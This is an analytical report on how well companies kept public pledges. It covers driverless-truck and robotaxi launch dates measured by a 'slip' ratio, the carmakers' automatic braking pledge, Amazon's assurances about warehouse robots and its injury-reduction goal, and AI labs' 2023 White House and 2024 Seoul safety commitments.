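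Aurora develops driving systems for long-distance trucks. In July 2021, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it said it would launch a driverless freight service in late 2023. It moved the date to 2024 and then, in October 2024, to April 2025, which it met with deliveries between Dallas and Houston. A single grade of "late" would hide that its estimate was wrong by 16 months when the launch was more than two years away, but right when it was six months away.

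### How to calculate slip

Slip is the time a company actually took divided by the time it said it would take, with both measured from the day of the promise:

slip = (date delivered − date promised on) ÷ (deadline − date promised on)

A slip of 1 means the company was on time, and a slip of 2 means it took twice as long as it had said.

Tesla's promise of April 2019 had a deadline of the end of 2020, 20 months later. The first paid rides came in June 2025, after 74 months, so the slip is 74 ÷ 20, or 3.7. Those cars had human monitors, and the first public rides without them came in January 2026, after 81 months, which makes the slip about 4. Musk also promised a million robotaxis. Tesla still did not have them in December 2026, after more than 91 months, so the slip for the full promise is at least 4.5 and still rising. The assessor needs to choose which event counts as delivery before calculating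 the slip, and state that choice beside the result.

The same calculation gives about 1.5 for Aurora's first date, 3.3 for Waymo's and 2.2 for GM's, if Cruise's small night-time service counts as delivery. A given delay produces a higher ratio when the promised period is short, so it is best to report the delay in months as well. Waymo was 21 months late and Aurora 16, but Waymo's ratio is more than twice as high because it had allowed itself only nine months.

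Ford never delivered its promised driverless car, so it has no delay to measure. An average that excludes such companies makes the record look better than it is, because it omits the worst failures. An assessor who wants an average should also report the number of abandoned projects, or use the median and count each abandoned project's delay as longer than that of any finished one.

### When a missed date is good news

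A company that promises both a launch date and a safety standard may be unable to keep both. If it misses the date because the vehicle has not met the standard, the delay shows that the standard constrains the company to some degree. The delay will disappoint investors, but it is safer for other road users and gives people a reason to believe the next limit the company sets for itself.

Every late company can say it is putting safety first. One test of that excuse is whether the company published its safety standard before it was late, as Aurora did. In August 2021 it released the framework for its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that its trucks were acceptably safe to drive without a human. It said it would not launch until the case was complete for the route in question, and it later regularly published the share of the work it had finished. In October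 2024, with the launch due within weeks, it announced that the remaining validation would take until April 2025. The delay was expensive, because Aurora was spending roughly $150 million a quarter and had almost no revenue.

This supports the view that Aurora's last delay, of about four months, was for safety. The earlier delay, from late 2023 to 2024, looks more ordinary, because in 2022 the driving system still lacked some of the abilities it needed on the motorway, so a safety standard was not holding back a finished product. Aurora also wrote the safety case and decided for itself when it was complete, so outsiders can tell that the company waited but not whether it waited long enough.

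In May 2025, a few weeks after its first driverless trips, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora said that Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for this because the vehicle contained prototype parts, and that the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety. If keeping the pledge meant running a truck with an empty cab, Aurora kept it and then partly reversed it.

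Waymo's choice in 2018 is a similar case. It could have kept its promise in full by the promised date if it had removed the safety drivers, but it opened on time and kept them for almost two more years. Tesla may deserve the same credit for removing its monitors in Austin slightly late. However, it had not published a standard that the cars needed to meet first, so nobody outside the company can say whether a safety limit caused the delay.

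Cruise was cautious at first. In July 2019 its chief executive, Dan Ammann, announced that it would miss the 2019 date because it needed much more testing, and he refused to set another. By 2023, under a different chief executive, Kyle Vogt, it was expanding fast and had started operating or testing in more than a dozen cities. That August, California allowed it to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire service. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state asked it to halve its fleet there while officials investigated. Cruise agreed but carried on expanding elsewhere.

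On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists that its car had braked but did not mention the dragging. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection seems to have interrupted it, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

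Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, though it did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city and Vogt resigned. When Cruise's cars went back on the road in 2024, they had human drivers. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

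Haste alone does not explain the crash, since a human driver started it and a slower company's software might have had the same fault. An investor who looked only at dates would have thought in September 2023 that Cruise was finally catching up with its promises, but there were warning signs in how it treated officials who wanted it to slow down. Aurora, which was then about to miss its first deadline, had a driverless service 18 months later, while Cruise never ran one again after the crash.

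### The pledge that 20 carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on virtually all new light vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, announced the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety (IIHS, 2016).

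Few other pledges about automation have been as easy to check. Each carmaker committed to fit automatic braking on 95% of the cars and trucks of up to 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kg) that it made for the US market between 1 September 2022 and 31 August 2023. The carmakers also agreed on a performance test so that no company could count ineffective systems. IIHS and NHTSA published each company's figure every year, which may have helped keep the slower companies progressing.

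Four of the 20 companies had reached the threshold in the 2019 report, 10 in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. All 20 had reached it by the December 2023 report, IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

Several carmakers reached the threshold late but within the deadline. GM went from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Jaguar Land Rover (75% to 99%), Maserati (71% to 96%) and Porsche (70% to 96%) made similar jumps. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Chrysler, had risen from well below the threshold to 96% a year earlier. Carmakers tend to add equipment when they redesign a model, so progress comes in steps and a straight line through past years predicts future progress poorly. In the summer of 2022, an assessor might reasonably have expected GM to fail. A company that is behind schedule on something it already knows how to do can often catch up quickly.

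The figures come from the manufacturers, which did not have to send updates after they met the target, so IIHS carried over some older numbers, including Tesla's 100%. The count of successful firms is cumulative, so Honda was among the 15 that had fulfilled the pledge by 2022, although only 93% of its vehicles had the brakes that year. It reached 100% in 2023. The percentages may leave out cars with manual gearboxes, for which the companies had two extra years.

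Heavier vehicles are a more serious exception. In the 2016 announcement, the carmakers promised automatic braking on virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. By 2023, IIHS was describing the test for that deadline as automatic braking on 95% of a company's entire production, heavy and light together. That test is much easier to pass because a carmaker's many light vehicles can make up for heavy trucks without the brakes. GM passed it in 2023 with automatic braking on only 6% of its heavier vehicles. Ford passed with 78%, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs. Assessments of this half of the pledge should use the 2016 wording and count heavy trucks separately.

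Every company that pledged to fit automatic braking to its light vehicles did so on time, including Tesla, Ford and GM, which had missed their dates for driverless cars. The difference lay in the difficulty of the task rather than in the companies' honesty. Automatic braking was already on sale in 2016, and the companies only had to pay for it and install it in their own factories. No company had yet run a taxi service without drivers, and none could be sure when it would be able to.

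### Was the braking pledge too easy?

Critics object that the carmakers kept the pledge because its requirements were so low. To pass, a system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 mph and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph and still pass. The pledge did not require systems to work at motorway speeds or to brake for pedestrians.

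Modest braking is still useful. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 25 to 15 mph removes 64% of it. IIHS found that systems with both a warning and automatic braking halve rear-end crashes, and it expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. That estimate probably overstates the pledge's effect, since some carmakers would have fitted the systems anyway to satisfy customers or win safety awards. Many of the systems carmakers fitted could also detect pedestrians, which the awards required but the pledge did not.

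The other criticism is that the pledge may have delayed regulation. Consumer groups petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016, two months before the announcement. The agency refused a year later, citing the industry's commitment among its reasons. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA proposed one in 2023 and finalized it in 2024. It is far stricter than the pledge. Cars must be able to brake automatically at up to 90 mph and must avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests, some of them in the dark. The rule gave major carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

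Defenders of the pledge reply that a rule would have taken longer. In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could, because the agency did not think it could require it before 2025. Its later record suggests that even 2025 was optimistic. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all of them late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

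Nobody can know what NHTSA would have done without the pledge. The braking rule took about six years from proposal to its original deadline, so a rule proposed in 2017 might have taken effect around 2023, about when the pledge did. But it would probably have been weaker than the 2024 rule. The pledge most likely got basic low-speed braking into cars at least as early as a law would have. It did not cover braking at high speeds or for pedestrians at night, and waiting to regulate may have delayed that technology by several years.

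On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the stricter rule too, giving major carmakers until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032 to comply. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final decision, although the title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light.

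The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Chase, 2026, *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*). According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group found the decision particularly hard to understand when the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. If the extension goes ahead, major carmakers will have had about 88 months to comply instead of 64, or 1.4 times as long. That ratio is close to Aurora's, even though this deadline is legally binding.

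## Warehouses: what Amazon and others said about robots, jobs and injuries

Companies that tell warehouse workers that robots will not replace them rarely give a percentage, a deadline or a test, as the carmakers did in their braking pledge. Amazon, the second-largest employer in the United States after Walmart, has made such assurances for years, and no outsider can show whether it has kept them. In 2021 it also set a numerical goal for worker injuries, and outsiders can check its results against that goal fairly closely.

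### Amazon's assurances since 2012

In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves of products to workers who would otherwise have to walk to them. Amazon (2012) described the technology as "another way to improve productivity". As it installed more robots, the company began to deny that they were taking jobs. It said on an undated web page, written when robots worked in 26 of its 175 fulfilment centres, that it had added about 300,000 full-time jobs since 2012, "disproving the misconception that machines are replacing humans in the workforce". It repeated the argument with larger numbers in June 2022.

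At a conference in 2025, Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, said that the robots would replace long-standing tasks and not long-serving workers, and added, "We will never run out of things to do for our employees" (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). His statement covers people who already work at Amazon, but not those who would have applied for a job there.

| Date | Robots | Employees worldwide | What Amazon said |
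|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Kiva purchase | 88,400 | The robots will improve productivity |
| June 2022 | 520,000 | 1.52 million | It has added over a million jobs alongside the robots |
| 2025 | 1 million | 1.58 million | Robots replace tasks, not long-serving workers |
| 2026 | More than 1 million | More than 1.5 million | It will hire a record 300,000 people for the holidays |

Amazon has not published a recent count of its robots, so the 2026 figure is vague. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, puts it at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million. That would be about one robot for each employee counted in Amazon's latest sustainability report.

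Amazon's argument from job growth never proved that robots don't reduce hiring, because a company that adds 300,000 jobs with robots might have added 400,000 without them. The argument also became harder to make between June 2022 and September 2025, when the number of robots nearly doubled but the number of employees rose by less than 4%. But Amazon hired so many people during the pandemic that its job growth would probably have slowed even without more robots.

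### The internal plans

In October 2025 The New York Times described internal Amazon strategy documents in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's US workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million. Its automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it sold. In 2024 executives had told the board they hoped automation would let Amazon continue to avoid adding to its US workforce, even though they expected it to sell twice as many products by 2033. Amazon would then avoid more than 600,000 hires.

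Amazon's robotics team had an "ultimate goal" of automating 75% of operations. The goal has no date, and its scope is unclear. The Independent's *Amazon ‘plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots’* applies the 75% only to hubs for superfast delivery, while The New York Times applies it to operations in general.

Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete and misleading picture. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, told The Independent that the documents appeared to reflect "the perspective of just one team" and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy. Amazon added that this team is not involved in hiring. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's operations worldwide, said the company has long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in new rural delivery depots.

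The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a team that builds robots has good reason to promise large savings, and engineers' forecasts for new technology are often too optimistic. In the same week as the newspaper's report, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms that would "work alongside" employees. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations by 25 February 2026 but planned to reuse the underlying technology, according to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

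But the plans had gone beyond one team. Executives presented them to the board in March 2024, and the directors pressed for more savings. By that autumn the robotics team had cut the cost of the plan to under $10 billion and raised the savings it expected from 2025 through 2027 to $12.6 billion. Amazon had also opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, as a template. With about a thousand robots, the warehouse needed a quarter fewer workers in 2024 than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected it to need about half as many in 2026. The company planned to copy the design in about 40 facilities by the end of 2027.

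None of this strictly contradicts what Amazon had said in public, because a company can keep all its current workers and still decline to hire 600,000 more.

The documents also show that staff considered avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in favour of "advanced technology", and replacing "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that collaborates with people. Amazon said it does not insist that executives avoid particular terms. Even so, a search of a company's statements for pledges about automation could miss some if it leaves out these softer terms.

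### Layoffs, hires avoided and jobs per package

"Robots will not replace our workers" could mean that no one will lose their job to a robot, that the company will hire as many people as it would without robots, or that each package will need as much human work as before. Amazon's figures for a single year illustrate how much these meanings differ. According to EcommerceBytes, Amazon had 1.551 million employees in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.578 million a year later, an increase of about 1.7%, while the number of units it sold rose 11%.

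Amazon's headcount rose by 27,000 over the year, so its assurance about layoffs appears to hold, although it may have dismissed some people because of robots.

To estimate how many hires Amazon avoided, an assessor has to guess how many people it would have needed without any gain in efficiency. If staff had grown in step with units, Amazon would have needed 1.551 × 1.11 = 1.722 million people, or 144,000 more than it had. Amazon's planners seem to have assumed slower growth. They expected that selling twice as many products would take about 600,000 people on top of the existing 1.2 million, or 50% more staff. At that rate, 11% more units would have taken 5.5% more staff, and Amazon avoided only about 58,000 hires.

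The change in employees per unit can be calculated without such a guess. Staff grew by 1.7% and units by 11%, so employees per unit fell by 8.4% (1 − 1.017 ÷ 1.11).

Amazon is converting a warehouse with about 4,000 workers in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, to the Shreveport design. An internal analysis projected that it would handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. Amazon planned to shrink the workforce there without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave.

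| Measure | All of Amazon, 2024 to 2025 | Stone Mountain, as projected |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | No net loss of jobs | None planned |
| Hires avoided | 58,000 to 144,000 | Up to 1,600, if staff would have grown with items |
| Jobs per package | Down 8.3% | Down by up to 36% |

Amazon could therefore remove almost a third of the jobs at Stone Mountain without laying anyone off. It said the final number could change and that some other sites would have more employees after conversion.

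The company-wide figures are rough. They include office staff and programmers, who do not handle packages, and leave out temporary workers and contractors, such as most of the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels. They also do not show that robots caused the change, since better software or fuller vans would have the same effect. Amazon could always point to another cause, which also makes its assurance hard to disprove. The assurance has no end date either, so there is no set time to judge whether Amazon kept it.

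The best measure depends on who is using it. Current employees mostly need to know about layoffs, while hires avoided matter more to job seekers. The newspaper interviewed a man living near the Stone Mountain warehouse who had passed Amazon's initial screening but had seen no jobs listed there for five months. A local government should probably watch jobs per package and total permanent jobs, because it has to think about employment over ten or twenty years.

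Brady's promise of better work is easier to check. In Shreveport, more than 160 of about 2,000 employees are robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while pay for regular hourly workers starts at $19.50. Almost 5,000 people went through Amazon's robot maintenance apprenticeship between 2019 and 2025. These jobs pay more, but they are few compared with the 160,000 hires that Amazon's automation team expected to avoid.

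To be testable, an assurance would need a place, a number and a date. For example, Amazon could promise to employ at least 4,000 permanent staff at Stone Mountain until the end of 2030. Companies seldom volunteer such promises, though some union contracts contain comparable limits.

### Amazon's hiring since the documents leaked

Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season and a record 300,000 for 2026, according to *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (Bishop, 2026). When Amazon responded to the Times in 2025, it cited that year's seasonal hiring as evidence against the report. It declined to say how many of those roles would be permanent.

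Seasonal hiring is weak evidence because more holiday jobs would be consistent with both Amazon's public assurance and its private plan. Temporary staff do not appear in Amazon's headcount, and in its internal plan for Stone Mountain the company already expected the site to rely more on temporary workers once the robots were in place.

Reports from individual warehouses are more encouraging for Amazon. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a journalist's visit to a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort packages and shift trailers. The robots had not made the staff redundant, and more of the work was now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. However, The Independent noted that the average Amazon facility employed 670 people in 2025, the fewest in 16 years. Some of that fall may come from the many small delivery depots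 Amazon has opened, which lower the average even if no large warehouse cuts staff.

Amazon's largest recent layoffs were in its offices. In October 2025 it announced cuts of about 4% of its 350,000 corporate employees (Gulf News, *Amazon reports higher sales, earnings for 3Q on fast-growing web services*), and the following January it announced another 16,000. On 4 December 2026 it was cutting hundreds more jobs in its retail and human resources divisions (James, 2026, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*). Amazon told investors in October 2025 that it wanted a flatter organisation that makes decisions faster, and that neither AI nor cost was the main reason for the cuts, according to a summary of the call in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Four months earlier, though, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff to expect AI to shrink the corporate workforce over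 the next few years. These cuts don't contradict any assurance about warehouse robots, but they show that Amazon is willing to lay off large numbers of people, so it may not always rely on attrition in its warehouses.

### The goal of halving injuries

On 17 May 2021 Amazon (2021) announced a health and safety programme for all its US operations "with the aim of cutting recordable incident rates by 50 percent by 2025". A recordable incident is an injury or illness that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their regular work. The rate is the number of incidents per 100 full-time workers in a year. US employers must report these figures to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, which publishes them for each site.

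Amazon described halving the injury rate as an "aim", so it did not break a promise by missing the target. The target is still far easier to assess than the jobs assurance, because it has a quantity, a deadline and public data. But Amazon did not say whether it meant to halve the rate of 2019, 2020 or some other year, or whether the goal applied outside the United States.

The baseline year matters because, if it was 2019, about half of the promised reduction had already happened before Amazon announced the goal. Amazon's US rate was 8.7 in 2019, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). In its 2022 statement to shareholders, Amazon gave 2020 rates of 6.5 in the United States and 5.1 worldwide, down 25% and 24% from the year before.

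For the final year, 2025, Amazon reported a 14% fall in its worldwide injury rate, bringing the total fall since 2019 to 43%. That implies a worldwide rate of about 3.8. Amazon did not give a combined US figure for warehousing and courier work. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of the federal records by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, puts the US rate at 6.6 in 2020 and 6.0 in 2024. Amazon reported that its rate fell by 16% in US warehousing and 19% in US courier work in 2025. Applying those percentages to 6.0 gives an estimated US rate of about 5.

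| Where | Baseline year | Baseline rate | 2025 rate | Fall | Share of the promised fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2019 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 43% | 86% |
| Worldwide | 2020 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 25% | 50% |
| United States | 2019 | 8.7 | About 5 | About 43% | About 86% |
| United States | 2020 | 6.6 | About 5 | About 25% | About 50% |

On the outcome scale, the goal counts as kept in part under each of these readings. Amazon reached a 50% reduction only in US courier work, where the rate has fallen by 59% since 2019. In US warehousing, where most of the robots are, it fell by 39%.

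The 2020 baseline fits the announcement better. When Amazon said in May 2021 that it would halve its injury rate, listeners would naturally have assumed it was starting from the latest full year. Amazon can fairly object that 2020 was unusual. A Senate committee found that injuries fell that year after Amazon relaxed its productivity demands to make room for pandemic precautions, and by the unions' count the rate jumped to 7.9 in 2021. Halving the 2020 rate was therefore harder than halving the 2019 rate. But Amazon knew its 2020 figures when it chose the goal, and it could have named 2019 if it meant that year.

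Amazon reported the result without mentioning the goal. Its account of 2025 measures progress from 2019 and describes a new aim, with no number or date, to "set the benchmark for safety excellence" in every industry where it operates. Without public injury records, no one outside the company could have checked whether it met the original goal.

Amazon and the unions are closer on total injuries than their language suggests. For 2022 the unions calculated a US rate of 6.9 and Amazon reported 6.7, according to Insurance Journal (2023). They disagree mainly about which comparisons are fair. Amazon compares its warehouses with the average for warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, which is higher than the average for all warehouses. The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, points out that Amazon accounts for 79% of the jobs in those large warehouses, so it is largely comparing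 itself with itself. The coalition compared Amazon with other companies' warehouses instead and found that its rate of serious injuries in 2024 was almost double theirs, at 5.9 against 3.0. Amazon has stood by its method. The dispute doesn't affect the 2021 goal, which compares Amazon only with its own past.

The Senate inquiry also found that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics obstructed injured workers' access to care beyond first aid, Michigan Public (2024) reported. This could affect the grade, because an injury that receives only first aid may never enter the federal records. Amazon accused the committee of twisting information "to support a false narrative". If the committee was right, the true injury rates are higher than the reported ones, but the reported trend would be wrong only if the practice became more or less common after 2020.

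Amazon prefers to emphasise its lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep people away from work and has fallen by 70% worldwide since 2019. In US federal records, lost-time injuries also fell between 2020 and 2024, from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, but injuries that put people on lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The combined rate barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.7. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have found lighter work for people it would once have sent home. Judging the company's goal by the lost-time rate instead of the recordable rate would make it look comfortably met.

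### Whether robots make the work safer

Amazon partly credits its progress on injuries to its robots, which lift and carry heavy loads. An April 2025 study in *ILR Review* partly supports this. Severe injuries were 40% less common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). But less severe injuries were 77% more common, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) also reports. Amazon workers posting on Reddit described the robotic sites as physically easier but more repetitive, faster and more mentally tiring, which may explain this pattern.

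Amazon's goal used the recordable injury rate, which gives a strained wrist the same weight as a crushed hand. A robot that prevents a few severe injuries but causes many minor ones could therefore make the rate worse. Amazon might reasonably have argued for a measure that gives severe injuries more weight, but that argument would have been more convincing in 2021 than after the results came in.

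### Walmart, Salesforce and Klarna

Walmart's statement was easier to check than Amazon's. In September 2025 its executives said they expected its global headcount to stay at about 2.1 million for the next three years, even as the business grew and AI changed almost every job. The forecast covered shops and offices as well as warehouses, and readers can check it against Walmart's annual reports. But Walmart could still replace many workers with machines without missing the forecast. If sales grew by 4% a year, a flat headcount would mean 11% fewer jobs per dollar of sales after three years. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 could also hide the loss of tens of thousands of jobs.

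In the summer of 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, played down fears of mass layoffs among office workers, saying that AI augments people and does not necessarily replace them. Within about two months, he told a podcast that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a drop of 44%, because AI agents were doing part of the work. Salesforce explained that it no longer needed to fill support jobs when people left and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. It did not account publicly for all 4,000 jobs, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it laid off. The cut did not directly contradict Benioff's earlier statement, because he had said only that AI does "not necessarily" replace people.

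In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

The new hiring started as a small pilot and Klarna kept the assistant, though many commentators treated the hiring as proof that the automation had failed. Later in 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The company's own workforce had already shrunk from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it did not replace people who left. Most of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors and were not counted in those figures, so even a promise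 to keep every Klarna employee would not have protected them.

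## AI labs: pledges to test, report and accept review

Outsiders could check Amazon's injury goal because a federal regulator publishes injury records for every site. When AI labs made their first joint safety pledges in 2023, no regulator published comparable records about the labs. Most of the evidence on whether they kept those pledges comes from documents they chose to release, so outsiders can find out what a lab has announced much more easily than what it has done.

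Most of these pledges are procedural, and none depends on a scientific breakthrough, so the labs should have been able to keep them, as the carmakers did with automatic braking.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all 16 companies.

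| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangerous behaviour | 3 |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Model weight security | To protect the numbers that make up a trained model from theft | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
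| Watermarking | To help people recognise sound and images made by AI | 4 |
| Public reporting | To publish what models can and cannot do, and how they did in safety tests | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | To advance safety research, protect privacy and children, and empower safety teams | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and education about AI | 3 |

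The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so under them a company could release a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best without having to test it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

Each indicator is an excerpt from the commitments, which avoids grading a paraphrase, but many excerpts were too vague to apply as written. One promise was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave a point for this if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only two companies earned it.

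Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. By chance, they would have agreed on about half. The promises are probably too loose to grade precisely, since two careful researchers read the same documents and disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers.

The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This treats companies evenly, since each controls its own score, but a newspaper exposé could not lower a company's score.

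OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple did worst, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52%, and Wang and colleagues give the same figure in the final version of October 2025.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that joined in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the extra two months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. A lab that trains the most advanced models has its own reasons to test them for dangerous behaviour, and would probably do some of this testing without a pledge.

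The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points (17%) across three indicators, and eleven of them earned none.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company had taken the step, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

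That commitment was to publish, so a zero is close to proof of a broken promise. It accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, or 112 of the 480 judgements. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven, which covered reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses.

Most zeros among the other 368 judgements fall under "impossible to test". A company might protect its model weights extremely well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description of its security would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, but note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. Some companies on the list largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

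The points that companies earned can also mislead. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because it belonged to a consortium that the US government set up, whether or not it shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

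Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, mainly because nine of the companies make no models that produce sound or images and so automatically received all four points. Excluding those 36 points from both the total earned and the total available would lower the overall average from 52% to about 48%.

Both figures are the share of promised steps for which companies had published evidence, not the share they carried out. They could understate compliance where companies had good reason for secrecy and overstate it where the researchers had to rely on a company's own account. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they would have done anyway.

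Melissa Heikkilä got similar results by asking the companies directly. Wang and colleagues describe her *MIT Technology Review* article, for which she wrote to the first seven signatories a year after they signed and got answers from six. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

### The Seoul deadline

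The next round of pledges, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later, and the government was still adding names on 7 February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess such risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below it. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by then, so this pledge is far easier to grade than most of the White House commitments.

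In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies that had published policies of this kind, all of them among the 20 signatories. The original 16 signatories had nearly nine months to comply, and their results were as follows.

| Result at the Paris summit | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had already published a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one after signing and before the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
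| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Not on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 companies (56%) had a finished framework by the deadline, but three of those had already published theirs when they signed. Of the other 13, six (46%) finished in time. The 46% figure is better for predicting how companies will treat a similar pledge, though 13 companies are too few for it to be precise.

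METR counted only policies on severe risks from the most advanced models, so a company missing from the list may still have published something else, such as a general statement of principles for responsible AI. Such a statement would not satisfy the Seoul wording either.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its draft on the day the summit opened. The draft applied to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May 2025 that this second deadline had passed as well. The finished framework appeared that August. Measured from the Seoul pledge, xAI took 1.7 times as long as it had promised, a slip slightly worse than that of Aurora's first driverless trucks.

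The Midas Project also graded the frameworks' content, so a company could publish on time and still get a poor mark. METR's count is more objective, because people are unlikely to disagree about whether a document exists. But a thin framework counts as much as a thorough one, and a company that only wants to be on the list can write a thin one in a few days.

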